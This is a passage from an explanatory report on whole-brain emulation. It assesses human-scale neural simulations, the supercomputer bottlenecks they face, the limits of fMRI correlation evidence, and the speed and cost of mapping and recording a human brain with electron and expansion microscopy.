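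The simulation also has too few synapses. Lu and colleagues gave each neuron an average of 1,000 inputs, or 100 in the cerebellum, and note that real neurons can have as many as 10,000. Those averages imply 23.9 trillion connections, exactly half the reported total. The reported total may count each connection twice, once for each of two receptor types.

In the largest run to date, from September 2026, Feng, Lyu and colleagues simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses (*CerebroSim*, 2026). They used LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen that became the world's fastest supercomputer in June, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). The wiring again came from MRI and diffusion scans. The main computation took about 2,900 seconds, but Feng and colleagues do not report how much brain time it simulated, so its speed relative to real time is unknown. They left out plasticity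 because biologists do not yet know enough to set its parameters across a whole brain.

Reports about JUPITER, Europe's fastest supercomputer, have claimed more than the evidence supports. Tangermann wrote in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* that a German-led team had shown that a network the size of the human cortex, with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, could run on it. Those numbers match a projection by Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*. The largest network they ran had about 230 million neurons and used 1,024 GPUs of Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer. For larger networks, they had four GPUs each build its share of the network, without running it, and measured how much memory and time that took. Another brain project on JUPITER, described in NVIDIA's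 *At ISC, JUPITER Shows What Exascale Science Looks Like*, is an AI model that analyses images of brain tissue and does not simulate neurons.

### A smaller brain in more detail

In 2025, the Allen Institute in Seattle, the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo and several partners simulated a mouse cortex. They divided each neuron into hundreds of compartments, which captures some of the activity in dendrites that the human-scale models leave out. GeekWire (2025) reports that Fugaku, the K computer's successor, needed at most 32 seconds to compute one second of activity. The data came from the Allen Institute's databases of mouse cell types and of the connections between brain regions. The model has no neuromodulators and only a rough version of sensory input.

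Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told GeekWire that a simulation of a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, could fit on Fugaku. If computing time rose in proportion to the number of neurons, however, a macaque model with equally detailed neurons would take five to six hours to simulate one second of activity. Arkhipov also cautioned that a brain model can run without being complete or accurate, and that a realistic one would need much more experimental data.

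### Why the machines are slow

A simulation of this kind repeats a cycle at every time step. Each node updates the voltages of its own neurons, sends any spikes to the nodes that hold the receiving neurons, and adds incoming spikes to its own neurons' inputs. In the Digital Twin Brain, each step is one millisecond, so the nodes repeat the cycle 1,000 times for each second of simulated activity. No node can begin the next step until all the others have finished, so the slowest node limits the speed of the whole simulation. Some parts of the brain have more connections or fire more often than others, which makes the work hard to divide evenly.

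The messages are also too small to use the network efficiently. The average message in CerebroSim is 357 bytes, but the links between nodes come close to full speed only with packets of about 4,000 to 8,000 bytes. If the program sent each message separately, it would use about 4% of the network's capacity. The number of messages is also very large, since each of the roughly 295,000 processes sends its spikes to 19,000 others on average.

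The K computer run shows how this cost can grow with the size of the machine. Yamaura and colleagues kept the amount of tissue per node the same and added more nodes:

| Seconds of computing per second of activity | 40,000 nodes | 82,944 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Updating neurons | 148 | 150 |
| Updating synapses | 229 | 225 |
| Communication | 48 | 202 |
| Total | 425 | 578 |

The time spent simulating neurons and synapses hardly changed, but communication took four times as long. The researchers suggest this may be because neighbouring pieces of tissue ended up on distant nodes and small differences in workload left more nodes waiting.

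Communication still took only about a third of the total time, and arithmetic accounts for little of the rest. At five operations per update, updating 68 billion neurons 10,000 times takes 3.4 × 10¹⁵ operations, or 0.3 seconds at the K computer's top speed. The model's neurons are somewhat more complex than this assumes, but even ten times as many operations would take only 3 seconds, and the machine needed 150. It probably spent much of the difference fetching scattered data from memory.

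As a result, brain simulations use only a small fraction of a supercomputer's rated speed. CerebroSim sustained 24.4 petaflop/s (2.44 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s), about 1% of its nodes' theoretical peak. That is typical of programs that move a lot of data. LineShine scored 22 petaflop/s on a standard benchmark that imitates such programs, according to TOP500. The mouse cortex run simulated detailed neurons, but its fraction was not much higher. Feng and colleagues put its speed at 7.3 petaflop/s, less than 2% of Fugaku's score on the main speed test.

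These results make the earlier estimates of computing power look optimistic. The middle estimate for an emulation that learns was 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, which is below LineShine's rated speed. But at the speed CerebroSim sustained, one second of brain activity would take about 49 seconds to compute. An emulation this slow would be far less useful for research.

Better software can recover some of the lost time. Signals in a real brain take time to travel along axons, and in CerebroSim the average delay is about 76 time steps. The program uses this delay to bundle small messages and send them while the processors do other work. This increased the overall speed by 59% to 262% compared with standard communication software. Running the whole-brain model on four times as many nodes made the program almost four times faster.

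The team reached the limit of this approach with a model of half a brain. Efficiency was 93% on 9,216 nodes but fell to 71% on 18,432, because each node had too little computation left to keep it busy while data moved between nodes. Adding nodes therefore brings diminishing gains, which could keep a simulation from reaching real time however many processors it uses.

Some smaller networks also run slower than real time. Golosio and colleagues' model of the visual areas of a macaque's cortex, with 4.1 million neurons, ran about 15 times slower than real time on 32 GPUs. By contrast, Yamaura and colleagues reported running a model of a cat-sized cerebellum, with a billion neurons, in real time on 1,024 specialised processors. The cerebellum's short, regular connections probably helped.

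A brain-inspired chip that stores data and computes in the same memory array could greatly reduce the time spent fetching data. *Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’* (Chik, 2026) reports that a Chinese team has built such a chip and says it is up to 478 times faster than Nvidia's A100 GPU. A human-scale model would still need many chips, which would have to exchange spikes.

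### What a network of the right size proves

The human-scale runs show that existing hardware can store and simulate a network of 86 billion simple neurons. Lu and colleagues also checked their program's calculations by running a small test network both inside the full model and separately on an ordinary processor. The neurons in both runs spiked at the same times, to the millisecond. This is good evidence that the software works as intended, but it does not show that the network behaves like a brain.

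CerebroSim's wiring holds little biological information because its synapses are random draws from a few statistical distributions. To save memory, the program can discard the synapses and recreate them from a random-number formula whenever a neuron fires. In a test on part of the brain, this method and a more compact index cut memory use by 78%. Golosio and colleagues note that the Digital Twin Brain does not store individual synapses either. In an emulation, each synapse would have its own measured strength, the product of one brain's development and learning, and no formula could regenerate it. An emulation would therefore need more memory than these runs did, even with the same number of synapses.

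Thomas Nowotny, who works on brain simulation at the University of Sussex, made the same distinction. Tangermann quotes him as saying that researchers may be able to make simulations the size of a brain, but cannot make simulations of the brain.

### What the Digital Twin Brain's correlations measure

The strongest published evidence that a human-scale model resembles a real brain is the Digital Twin Brain's match to functional MRI. This type of scan measures the level of oxygen in the blood, which changes over several seconds when the neurons nearby become more active. Lu and colleagues converted the model's spikes into a predicted blood signal for each voxel and compared it with the real one using the correlation coefficient

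r = Σ(xₜ − x̄)(yₜ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xₜ − x̄)² × Σ(yₜ − ȳ)²)

where *x*ₜ and *y*ₜ are the real and simulated signals at time *t*, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. A value of 1 means that the two signals rise and fall exactly in step, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

For a person at rest, the average correlation was 0.93, but the researchers had adjusted the model to produce it. Each time a new scan image came in, about every 0.8 seconds, their method compared it with the model's output and changed the strength of the synapses in each voxel to bring the two closer together. They then ran the model again with this changing series of strengths. They also shifted one signal by two images because that gave the highest correlation. The 0.93 therefore shows that the model can follow a signal when it is repeatedly adjusted to match it, but not that the model could have predicted the signal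 by itself.

The number of neurons hardly affects the fit. Lu and colleagues made these adjustments on a version with 200 million neurons and 100 synapses per neuron, and report that larger versions produce very similar blood signals. If a network with about 1/430 of the brain's neurons fits the scans just as well, a good fit is not evidence that the full-sized network has the right neurons or wiring.

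In a second experiment, the same author lay in the scanner and rated how pleasant 30 pictures were. This was a better test, because the researchers adjusted only the input to the main visual area and left the rest of the brain with its settings from the resting scan. In the visual area the correlation was 0.98, again because they had fitted it. Across the whole brain it averaged 0.53, with 0.79 in the cerebellum but only 0.35 in the brainstem. Regions with more connections to the visual area tended to match better, which suggests that the scanned wiring carries some useful information about how activity spreads. But a correlation of 0.53 accounts for only about 28% of the variation in a signal, and some of that could reflect many regions responding to the pictures at the same moments, which a much cruder model could also reproduce.

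The simulated activity also predicted the author's ratings of the pictures, with a correlation of 0.575. The researchers trained a statistical model to link his real brain activity to his ratings, then applied it to the simulated activity. But the simulation had received the signal from his real visual cortex for each picture. Any information about his reaction in that signal could have passed through the network to the prediction, so the result does not show that the simulated brain evaluated the pictures.

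Even a perfect match to the scans would leave most of the brain's workings undetermined. A voxel in the model's cortex contains about 830,000 neurons, and its blood signal depends only on their overall activity, so a completely different set of neurons could fire in each voxel and produce the same scan. Lu and colleagues accept that fitting signals at this resolution does little to establish the model's value for neuroscience. A useful check would be to scramble the connections between voxels, repeat the fitting and measure how far the correlations fall. If they barely changed, the match would be due to the fitting procedure rather than the wiring.

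## Mapping the wiring of a human brain: speed and cost

Emulating a brain requires measuring its wiring. Human-scale simulations so far have instead generated most of their connections at random, based on statistics. The largest brain researchers have completely mapped is a fruit fly's, and a human brain is about 30 million times larger by volume, according to *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025). The methods used to map the fly brain also work on small samples of human tissue, so the main obstacles to mapping a whole human brain are the number of microscopes required, the cost, and the labour of checking the results.

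### From a brain to a wiring map

Mapping starts with fixation, in which technicians pump chemicals through an animal's brain as they kill the animal, to preserve the tissue's structure before it decays. They then remove the brain and cut it into slabs about a millimetre thick, because chemicals soak in slowly and microscopes can hold only small samples. Cutting also lets several microscopes image one brain at the same time.

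Next they stain the tissue and image all of it. The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres wide (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), and the gap between two neurons at a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometres. Zanichelli and colleagues report that specialists usually ask for voxels 10 to 20 nanometres across. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) gives a slightly looser limit of a few tens of nanometres.

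Software then aligns the images and works out which voxels belong to the same neuron, a step called segmentation. It sometimes breaks one neuron into several pieces (a split error) or joins pieces of different neurons (a merge error). Even rare mistakes matter because neurons are so long. An axon one millimetre long passes through 50,000 images spaced 20 nanometres apart, so a program that followed it correctly from one image to the next 99.99% of the time would still lose it about five times. Proofreaders correct these errors by hand.

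Mapping a brain's wiring destroys the brain because no microscope can resolve synapses deep inside intact tissue. Brain tissue scatters light, which limits imaging of single cells in a living brain to a depth of about 1 to 1.5 millimetres. Electron microscopes can image only a thin section or an exposed surface. A laboratory that keeps its sections can image them again, but it can't replace a lost section or observe the same brain alive. Emulating a particular person would therefore require that person's death, and technicians would have only one chance to prepare the tissue correctly.

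### Electron microscopy

Electron microscopes produced nearly all existing maps. Technicians soak the tissue in heavy metals such as osmium, which bind to cell membranes and make them stand out. In one method, they cut sections 30 to 100 nanometres thick and pass a beam of electrons through each one. In another, the microscope scans the surface of a block of tissue, a knife or ion beam shaves off a thin layer, and the process repeats.

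The fastest electron microscopes split their beam into 91 smaller ones that scan neighbouring areas at the same time. They can reach 3.6 billion voxels per second in short bursts, but Zanichelli and colleagues estimate an average of 100 to 200 million voxels per second over a year, including downtime for maintenance and changing samples. An advanced microscope costs between $0.5 million and $10 million, and about as much again to maintain over three to five years.

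The images are sharp enough to show the outline of every cell and the small sacs of transmitter inside a synapse. But they are grey and reveal little about which transmitters, receptors and ion channels a neuron has. They also rarely show gap junctions, the channels about 2 nanometres wide through which some cells exchange electrical signals directly.

### Expansion microscopy

An ordinary light microscope cannot separate two points closer together than about 250 nanometres, so it cannot follow the thinnest axons. Expansion microscopy, introduced in 2015, overcomes this limit by enlarging the tissue. Technicians embed a slice in a gel similar to the absorbent material in nappies, anchor the tissue's molecules to it and add water. The gel swells evenly in all directions, usually to between 4 and 16 times its original length. At 16-fold expansion, a 50-nanometre axon becomes 800 nanometres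 wide, which a light microscope can resolve.

The method also shows where particular proteins are, using antibodies that carry fluorescent dyes and attach to them. A single sample can therefore show both the wiring and the type of each synapse. Researchers have labelled about 20 proteins in one piece of tissue by staining it repeatedly.

The best demonstration of wiring mapping is LICONN (light-microscopy-based connectomics), published by Tavakoli and colleagues in 2025. They expanded pieces of mouse brain about 16-fold and used a standard microscope to image roughly 0.001 cubic millimetres of cortex in 6.5 hours. The resolution was about 20 nanometres sideways and 50 in depth. They traced the neurons with software developed for electron microscopy and then proofread the result, which was about as accurate as the best electron microscopy. They could also tell excitatory synapses from inhibitory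 ones and locate gap junctions between some cells.

This is strong evidence that light microscopes can map wiring, but the sample was only two-millionths of a mouse brain. Nobody has tried expansion on anything close to a whole human brain. Expanding a human brain 16-fold in each dimension would turn 1.2 litres of tissue into about 4,900 litres, and the slices would have to swell evenly enough for software to match their edges.

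X-ray imaging is a possible third method because X-rays penetrate much thicker tissue. A group of Asian and Australian synchrotrons (large machines that produce intense X-rays) plans to image a whole human brain with 300-nanometre voxels, and has reached one cubic millimetre per minute. At that speed, a single X-ray station would take 2.3 years to image the brain. But 300-nanometre voxels show cells and long fibres, not synapses, and imaging the same volume at 10 nanometres would take 27,000 times as many voxels. X-ray microscopes have resolved single synapses only in tiny samples under special laboratory conditions.

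### What researchers have mapped so far

The first complete connectome, of the worm *C. elegans*, appeared in 1986. John White, Sydney Brenner and their colleagues sliced several worms, photographed the sections with an electron microscope and traced about 300 neurons by hand. The work took more than ten years, according to Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains*, and cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money.

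Researchers published a complete map of a fruit fly larva's brain in 2023 and one of an adult fly's in 2024. For the adult map, Davi Bock's laboratory took 21 million images of one female's brain (The Transmitter, *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology*, 2026), and software traced the neurons. A consortium of 287 researchers in more than 76 laboratories, helped by volunteers, then spent about 33 person-years proofreading the traces, according to UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain*. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about 28 minutes per neuron. Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome* describes a later map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord.

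In mammals, researchers have imaged only small samples in enough detail to trace all the wiring.

| Tissue | Volume | Neurons | Proofreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, whole nervous system | Far below 1 mm³ | 302 | Complete |
| Adult fly, whole brain | Less than 0.1 mm³ | About 140,000 | Complete |
| Mouse visual cortex (MICrONS) | 1 mm³ | About 120,000 | About 1,700 axons by January 2025 |
| Human temporal cortex | 1 mm³ | About 16,000 cells | 104 cells at release in 2024 |

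The mouse sample comes from MICrONS, a consortium that the US intelligence research agency IARPA set up in 2016. The researchers recorded about 75,000 neurons while the mouse was alive, then imaged the same tissue with electron microscopes. Software found 523 million synapses. The dataset is one of very few that combine wiring and activity from one animal, and it covers about 0.2% of the mouse's brain.

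The human sample came from a patient who had epilepsy surgery. It is a little under a millionth of a brain, but the images took up 1.4 petabytes. Software found about 16,000 cells and 150 million synapses, and experts then needed more than 3.5 hours to correct each neuron. In both samples, most long axons leave the cubic millimetre. A whole-brain project would have to follow them to their ends, and some human axons run from the cortex to the lower part of the spinal cord.

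### Proofreading and the price of a mouse brain

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, studied how to map a whole mouse brain with electron microscopes. Schons summarises its estimates as $200 million to $300 million for imaging, $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading, and up to 17 years of work. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* estimates that the proofreading would take about 100,000 person-years.

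E11 Bio (2024), a nonprofit brain-mapping research organisation, states that proofreading accounts for more than 95% of the total cost. But in its breakdown of Wellcome's figures, aligning and segmenting the images costs another $800 million, which puts proofreading's share between 86% and 95%. Either way, a cheaper microscope would hardly have reduced the cost of mapping a mouse brain in 2023.

Wellcome's estimate comes to $100 to $300 per neuron, or about three hours of work. Two other sources give much higher figures. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate of 40 hours for one pyramidal neuron, a common type of large cell in the cortex, and Schons gives about $1,000 per neuron for rodents. These figures can all be right, because pyramidal neurons are among the hardest to trace, while three-quarters of a mouse's neurons are in the cerebellum and most of those are small. But the 40 hours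 cover only the part of the axon near the cell body, so full reconstruction could take longer.

### Google's PATHFINDER

The largest reduction in this cost comes from PATHFINDER, an AI system that Google researchers and their partners described in 2025. It divides the images into fragments of neurons that are unlikely to contain merge errors, then proposes many ways to join them. A second model, trained on thousands of human-checked neurons, scores how much each combined shape looks like a real neuron.

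In a test on all the axons in a sample of mouse cortex, PATHFINDER made about a tenth as many errors as the best earlier system. The researchers calculated that proofreaders could work up to 84 times faster. That figure is partly a projection, because it compares the new speed with earlier estimates for proofreading a whole mouse brain, which nobody has yet done. The images were also of unusually high quality, and Zanichelli and colleagues want to see the result repeated on other datasets.

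Schons gives the new speed as 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue per hour. If this means an hour of a person's time, a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres would take 7.4 million hours, or about 3,700 person-years. That is one twenty-seventh of Wellcome's estimate, so the size of the saving depends on the baseline. At $10 an hour, a rate Zanichelli and colleagues use for outsourced proofreaders, the work would cost about $74 million, and proofreading would no longer be the main expense of a mouse map.

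Human checking continues, however. *NEURD offers automated proofreading and feature extraction for connectomics* (*Nature*, 2025) presents another automated proofreading tool, but still describes checking after segmentation as necessary for large connectomes. Google has continued to improve its software by training it on artificial neuron shapes. Even so, *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping* (Januszewski and Rieger, 2026) says that reconstructing whole mammal brains "remains far out of reach". Januszewski led the work on PATHFINDER, so his caution deserves some weight.

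### Protein barcodes

E11 Bio wants to avoid most tracing errors by making neurons easier to tell apart. Its method, PRISM, uses harmless viruses to carry genes for 18 marker proteins into a living animal's brain. Each neuron receives a random selection of the genes and fills with the corresponding proteins, which serve as a barcode. After the animal dies, technicians expand the tissue about fivefold and stain for the proteins a few at a time. Software can then match two pieces of an axon by their barcodes even if the tissue between them is missing.

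If each protein is either present or absent, 18 proteins give 2¹⁸ combinations, or about 262,000. E11 Bio (2025) estimates that its barcodes are more than 750 times as diverse as the colours earlier methods used to tell neurons apart. In a test on about 0.01 cubic millimetres of mouse hippocampus, automatic tracing was eight times as accurate with barcodes as with a single colour, and the software matched neuron fragments across gaps of hundreds of micrometres.

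A whole brain would need more barcodes, but not a unique one for every neuron, because a fragment's position also helps to identify it. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that with 25 proteins, about 10 million of a human brain's 86 billion neurons, or roughly 0.01%, would share a barcode with a neuron they connect to.

Getting the genes into the neurons is harder. One of the better viruses for injection into the bloodstream reaches only 5 to 20% of brain cells. The neurons also have to make the marker proteins while alive, so mapping a human brain this way would require delivering genes to nearly every neuron before the person died. This is an engineering problem in mice, but in people it would be a serious medical intervention with no benefit to the patient, so barcodes are a less likely route to a human map than better tracing software.

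### The mouse programmes in late 2026

No laboratory has imaged a whole mouse brain in enough detail to map its synapses. The main effort to do so is BRAIN CONNECTS, a programme that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) started in 2023 with $150 million over five years. NINDS, the NIH institute for neurological disorders, lists eleven grants under the programme, some for electron microscopy of the mouse brain.

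Two of the projects each aim to image about 10 cubic millimetres, ten times as much as MICrONS. A Harvard-led team is working on the hippocampus, a region important for memory. NIH's *BRAIN CONNECTS* (2024) expects that dataset to exceed tens of petabytes, and a whole mouse brain has 50 times the volume. Changes in NIH's priorities in early 2025 appear to have disrupted the project's funding, though Zanichelli and colleagues reported later that year that the technical work was continuing without NIH. The Allen Institute leads the second project, which covers circuits that connect the cortex with deeper regions. Its grant runs until August 2028, according to NIH. Together, the two projects would cover about 4% of a mouse brain.

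The BRAIN CONNECTS programme is continuing. In May 2026 the NIH's BRAIN Initiative, which runs it, reissued a call for proposals for mapping technologies that can work at larger scales, with deadlines in July 2026 and February 2027 (BRAIN Initiative, 2026). The call describes BRAIN CONNECTS as a 10-year programme. In Britain, a programme at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge is meant to lead from the first vertebrate connectomes to the mouse (UKRI, *Scaling up connectomics at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology*). Bock's $19 million effort aims to make the imaging technology available across biology (The Transmitter, October 2026).

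In 2023, Wellcome recommended a target of 10 to 15 years for a complete wiring map of a mouse brain, which means 2033 to 2038. The McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* still gave 10 to 15 years in 2026, or 2036 to 2041. Schons sees a path to a mouse map in about five years for $100 million, using expansion microscopy, protein barcodes and PATHFINDER. But each of these methods has worked only on small samples, and no published project has combined all three.

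Some of the remaining problems have little to do with speed. *The mind of a mouse* lists the need to stain nearly a cubic centimetre of tissue evenly and to cut it without losing any sections. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain, so even a very low rate of lost sections would leave many gaps.

### How many microscopes a human brain would need

The time needed for imaging follows from the number of voxels and the speed of the microscope. A cubic millimetre contains 10¹⁵ voxels that are 10 nanometres across, so a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres contains 5 × 10¹⁷. At 200 million voxels per second:

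5 × 10¹⁷ ÷ (2 × 10⁸) = 2.5 × 10⁹ seconds, or about 80 years

One electron microscope would therefore take 80 years, and 20 microscopes would take four years. This projection by Zanichelli and colleagues assumes continuous operation, and nobody has carried out such a scan. A human brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres has 2,400 times as many voxels, so scanning it would take about 190,000 microscope-years.

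LICONN, an expansion microscopy method, images 0.001 cubic millimetres every 6.5 hours. At that speed, one microscope would image about 1.3 cubic millimetres per year, so a human brain would take about 900,000 microscope-years. This is slower than electron microscopy, but the team used a standard instrument not designed for speed.

The ExA-SPIM light microscope, which lights up a thin sheet of tissue at a time, already records 946 million voxels per second, 56 times LICONN's 17 million. Its developers imaged whole mouse brains, expanded threefold, in 24 hours per colour. If a microscope could record voxels this quickly at LICONN's resolution, the total for a human brain would fall to about 16,000 microscope-years.

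| Method | Tissue per microscope per year | Mouse brain | Human brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy, 91 beams | 6.3 mm³ | 80 microscope-years | 190,000 microscope-years |
| Expansion microscopy, LICONN's speed | 1.3 mm³ | 370 | 900,000 |
| Expansion microscopy, ExA-SPIM's speed at LICONN's resolution | 75 mm³ | 7 | 16,000 |

The last row depends on an instrument that nobody has built. With tissue expanded fourfold, ExA-SPIM resolves details of 250 nanometres sideways and 750 in depth. Expanding the tissue 16-fold would improve this to about 63 and 190 nanometres, still three to four times coarser than LICONN. ExA-SPIM's developers are working on a new lens that should reach 50 to 150 nanometres sideways with expansions of up to 12-fold, which would still be slightly too coarse to trace every neuron.

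The figure for electron microscopy is also optimistic, because it assumes an average speed at the top of the range. At 100 million voxels per second, it doubles from 190,000 to 380,000 microscope-years. Zanichelli and colleagues also cite an estimate of 300,000 microscope-years, or 30,000 electron microscopes working for ten years.

All these totals are for imaging each piece of tissue only once. If an emulation needs several rounds of staining to identify receptors and other molecules, each round adds imaging time.

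### Storing the images

At two bytes per voxel, scanning a human brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres produces 2.4 zettabytes of images (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). Zanichelli and colleagues give a range of 2 to 2.8 zettabytes for brains of different sizes. The human sample supports this, since its 1.4 petabytes per cubic millimetre would come to about 1.7 zettabytes for a whole brain. One uncompressed scan would take up about 15% of the world's total digital storage in 2025, which was around 16 zettabytes.

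Data storage would be expensive but is not what makes a human map infeasible today. One program compresses electron microscope images to 1/128 of their size without making the neurons harder to reconstruct, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. At that rate, a human scan would need about 19 exabytes, or 19 million terabytes. The finished connectome would be far smaller than the images, at a few petabytes. Scanning the brain in a year would generate about 600 terabits of raw data per second, but detectors at the particle physics laboratory CERN produce more than this and filter it immediately.

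### What a human map would cost

The lowest estimate is about $4 billion. This would buy 16,000 ExA-SPIM microscopes, enough to finish the scan in a year, at $250,000 each, the upper end of their price range. If the scan took five years, 3,200 microscopes would be enough, at a cost of $800 million. These figures cover only the microscopes, so staff, chemicals, tissue handling, storage and tracing would add to the cost.

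Schons expects the first human map to cost about $100 billion and later ones tens of billions, mainly because later projects could reuse the equipment. He starts from a cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars for a mouse map and multiplies by 1,000. That factor is a little low, because the cost depends more on the volume of tissue than on the number of neurons, and a human brain has 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain. At that ratio, even his most optimistic mouse figure, $100 million, would imply $240 billion for a human map.

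Electron microscopy would probably cost even more. If each microscope lasts five years, a human scan would wear out 38,000 of them. At $1 million to $20 million each, including maintenance, they would cost $38 billion to $760 billion. Scaling up Wellcome's estimate for imaging a mouse brain gives $480 billion to $720 billion, so the upper half of the first range is more realistic at current prices.

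| Estimate for one human brain | Cost | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Fast light microscopes only | About $4 billion | ExA-SPIM's speed at LICONN's resolution, and nothing else in the budget |
| Later maps (Schons) | Tens of billions | The equipment already exists and software does the proofreading |
| First map (Schons) | About $100 billion | The project buys its equipment and software does the proofreading |
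| Electron microscopy, imaging only | $480–720 billion | Wellcome's mouse estimate multiplied by 2,400 |

The choice of microscope explains most of the gap between the first and last rows. If fast light microscopes reach the resolution needed to trace neurons, imaging would no longer be the largest expense, and most of Schons's $100 billion would have to come from other parts of the work. Otherwise, mapping a human brain would cost hundreds of billions of dollars unless electron microscopes become much cheaper.

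None of these figures includes human proofreading, which could cost more than everything else. At 3.5 hours per neuron, as in the human sample, proofreading 86 billion neurons would take 300 billion hours, or about 150 million person-years. PATHFINDER's reported speed would cut this to 18 billion hours, which would cost about $180 billion at $10 an hour. So an improvement that makes a mouse brain affordable is not enough for a human one. To bring proofreading down to $4 billion, software would have to need only about 1/45 as much human help as PATHFINDER does.

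The cost of mapping a neuron fell from $16,500 for the worm to about $100 in recent projects on small animals, and *State of Brain Emulation 2025* projects about $1 by 2030. At that price, mapping a human brain would cost $86 billion. Doing it for $1 billion would require a cost of about one cent per neuron. The projection is uncertain because it extends a trend from worms, flies and fish to mammals, whose neurons are larger and take far longer to trace.

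## Recording activity and learning: the data that wiring does not give

A complete wiring map would still leave most of an emulation's parameters unknown. Researchers have had the connectome of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, and Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment that compared it with how signals travel. The experimenters used light to activate neurons in the worm's head while recording the others, and tested 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they have no synapse with.

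### Why the same wiring can behave differently

Two circuits with identical wiring can behave differently if their synapses differ in strength or their neurons have different numbers of each type of ion channel. Channels affect how readily a neuron fires and whether it fires steadily or in bursts. Neuromodulators and hormones alter both synapses and channels, so the same circuit can respond differently from one hour to the next.

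The biggest gap in the chemical data concerns neuropeptides, short chains of amino acids that neurons release as signals. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides and about 150 receptors for them, and biologists have matched 461 peptide-receptor pairs. Some neuropeptides act within seconds and others over hours. The body has no specific way of clearing them, so they can keep acting long after release. In the mouse brain, chemical analysis has found 500 to 850 peptides, about half of them classical neuropeptides. Yet Zanichelli and colleagues count working fluorescent sensors for only about 12 to 15 neuromodulators and neuropeptides. For most of these signals, modellers do not know when neurons release them in a living brain or how far they spread.

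Recordings of activity help to set the missing numbers, but different sets of numbers can fit the same recording. The integrate-and-fire neuron gives a simple example. If its input current is the strength of a synapse, *w*, multiplied by an incoming signal *s*, the equation for its voltage becomes

V(t + Δt) = V(t) + (Δt/τ) × (V₀ − V(t) + R × w × s(t))

The resistance *R* and the strength *w* appear only as a product. A cell with R = 1 and w = 2 therefore always has the same voltage as a cell with R = 2 and w = 1, and no recording of their ordinary activity, however long, can distinguish them. But if learning increases *w* by 1 in both cells, the first cell's response rises by half, while the second's doubles.

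An experimenter can distinguish the two cells by injecting a known current, because the second cell responds twice as strongly. Similarly, if two neurons in a network always fire together, a recording cannot show which of them drives a third, but activating one alone can. Researchers usually do this with optogenetics, which involves genetically engineering neurons to respond to light.

The number of such tests grows quickly with the size of the brain. A fruit fly's 140,000 neurons form about 20 billion ordered pairs. One proposal would use the connectome to skip pairs without a synapse, which would leave about 2 million pairs, or 0.01% of the total. The proposal assumes that unconnected neurons have little direct effect on each other, but the worm experiment gives some reason to doubt this. Nobody can run these tests in people, because optogenetics would require delivering genes to neurons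 throughout the brain and light to its deepest parts.

### How much of a brain researchers have recorded

Nobody has recorded every spike from every neuron in any brain. Zanichelli and colleagues count a recording as "whole-brain" if it covers more than 90% of the neurons at once, and no recording that resolves individual neurons has yet reached that threshold.

| Animal | Neurons recorded at once | Share of all neurons | Samples per second |
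|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | About 150 | About half | 1.7 |
| Zebrafish larva | About 70,000 | 70 to 80% | Usually 1 to 30 |
| Mouse | About 1 million | 1.4% | 2 |
| Human | About 100 | About a billionth | 10,000 or more |

The three animal recordings used calcium imaging. Calcium flows into a neuron when it fires, so researchers give neurons a gene for a protein that glows when it binds calcium, and film the glow through a microscope. One common version of the protein takes about 60 milliseconds to reach half its full brightness and 150 to fade by half. A mouse neuron sampled twice per second can also fire several times between images. The recordings therefore show which neurons are active but often miss individual spikes.

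The worm has the fewest neurons of the four but is hard to film because it moves. As it crawls, its head swings nearly twice its own width every second, and its body bends into shapes that tracking software cannot follow. According to Schons, the best recordings capture about half the neurons in a worm held still and less than a third in one that moves freely. Zanichelli and colleagues are more positive about moving worms, citing 16-minute recordings of about 150 neurons in about 60 of them.

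Electrodes can time spikes to the millisecond, but they pick up only the neurons near them. Some human recordings come from operations in which surgeons inserted a thin silicon probe into a patient's cortex for 10 to 20 minutes. Longer-lasting implants also pick up few neurons. The widely used Utah array can work for years but often records well under 150.

Voltage imaging could eventually combine the strengths of both methods. It uses proteins that change brightness with the voltage across a neuron's membrane. Researchers have used it to record more than 300 neurons in a mouse's cortex at 400 frames per second for over 20 minutes. But the proteins' brightness changes by only 2 to 50%, whereas calcium sensors can brighten more than tenfold. Voltage sensors therefore often need intense light, which damages the cells and usually limits a session to minutes.

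### The data rate for a human brain

Schons estimates the data rate of a full recording by allowing 200 samples per second for each neuron:

human brain: 8.6 × 10¹⁰ neurons × 200 = 1.72 × 10¹³ samples per second

best mouse recording: 10⁶ neurons × 2 = 2 × 10⁶ samples per second

A full human recording would therefore need a data rate 8.6 million times higher than today's best. Schons gives 20 samples per second for recordings of a million cells, which would reduce the gap to a factor of 860,000. But 200 samples per second is too slow to time spikes to the millisecond, and 1,000 samples per second would make the gap five times larger.

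Zanichelli and colleagues report that the data rate of neural recordings has risen about a hundredfold since 2008, which is a doubling roughly every two and a half years. At that rate, closing an 8.6-million-fold gap would take about 60 years.

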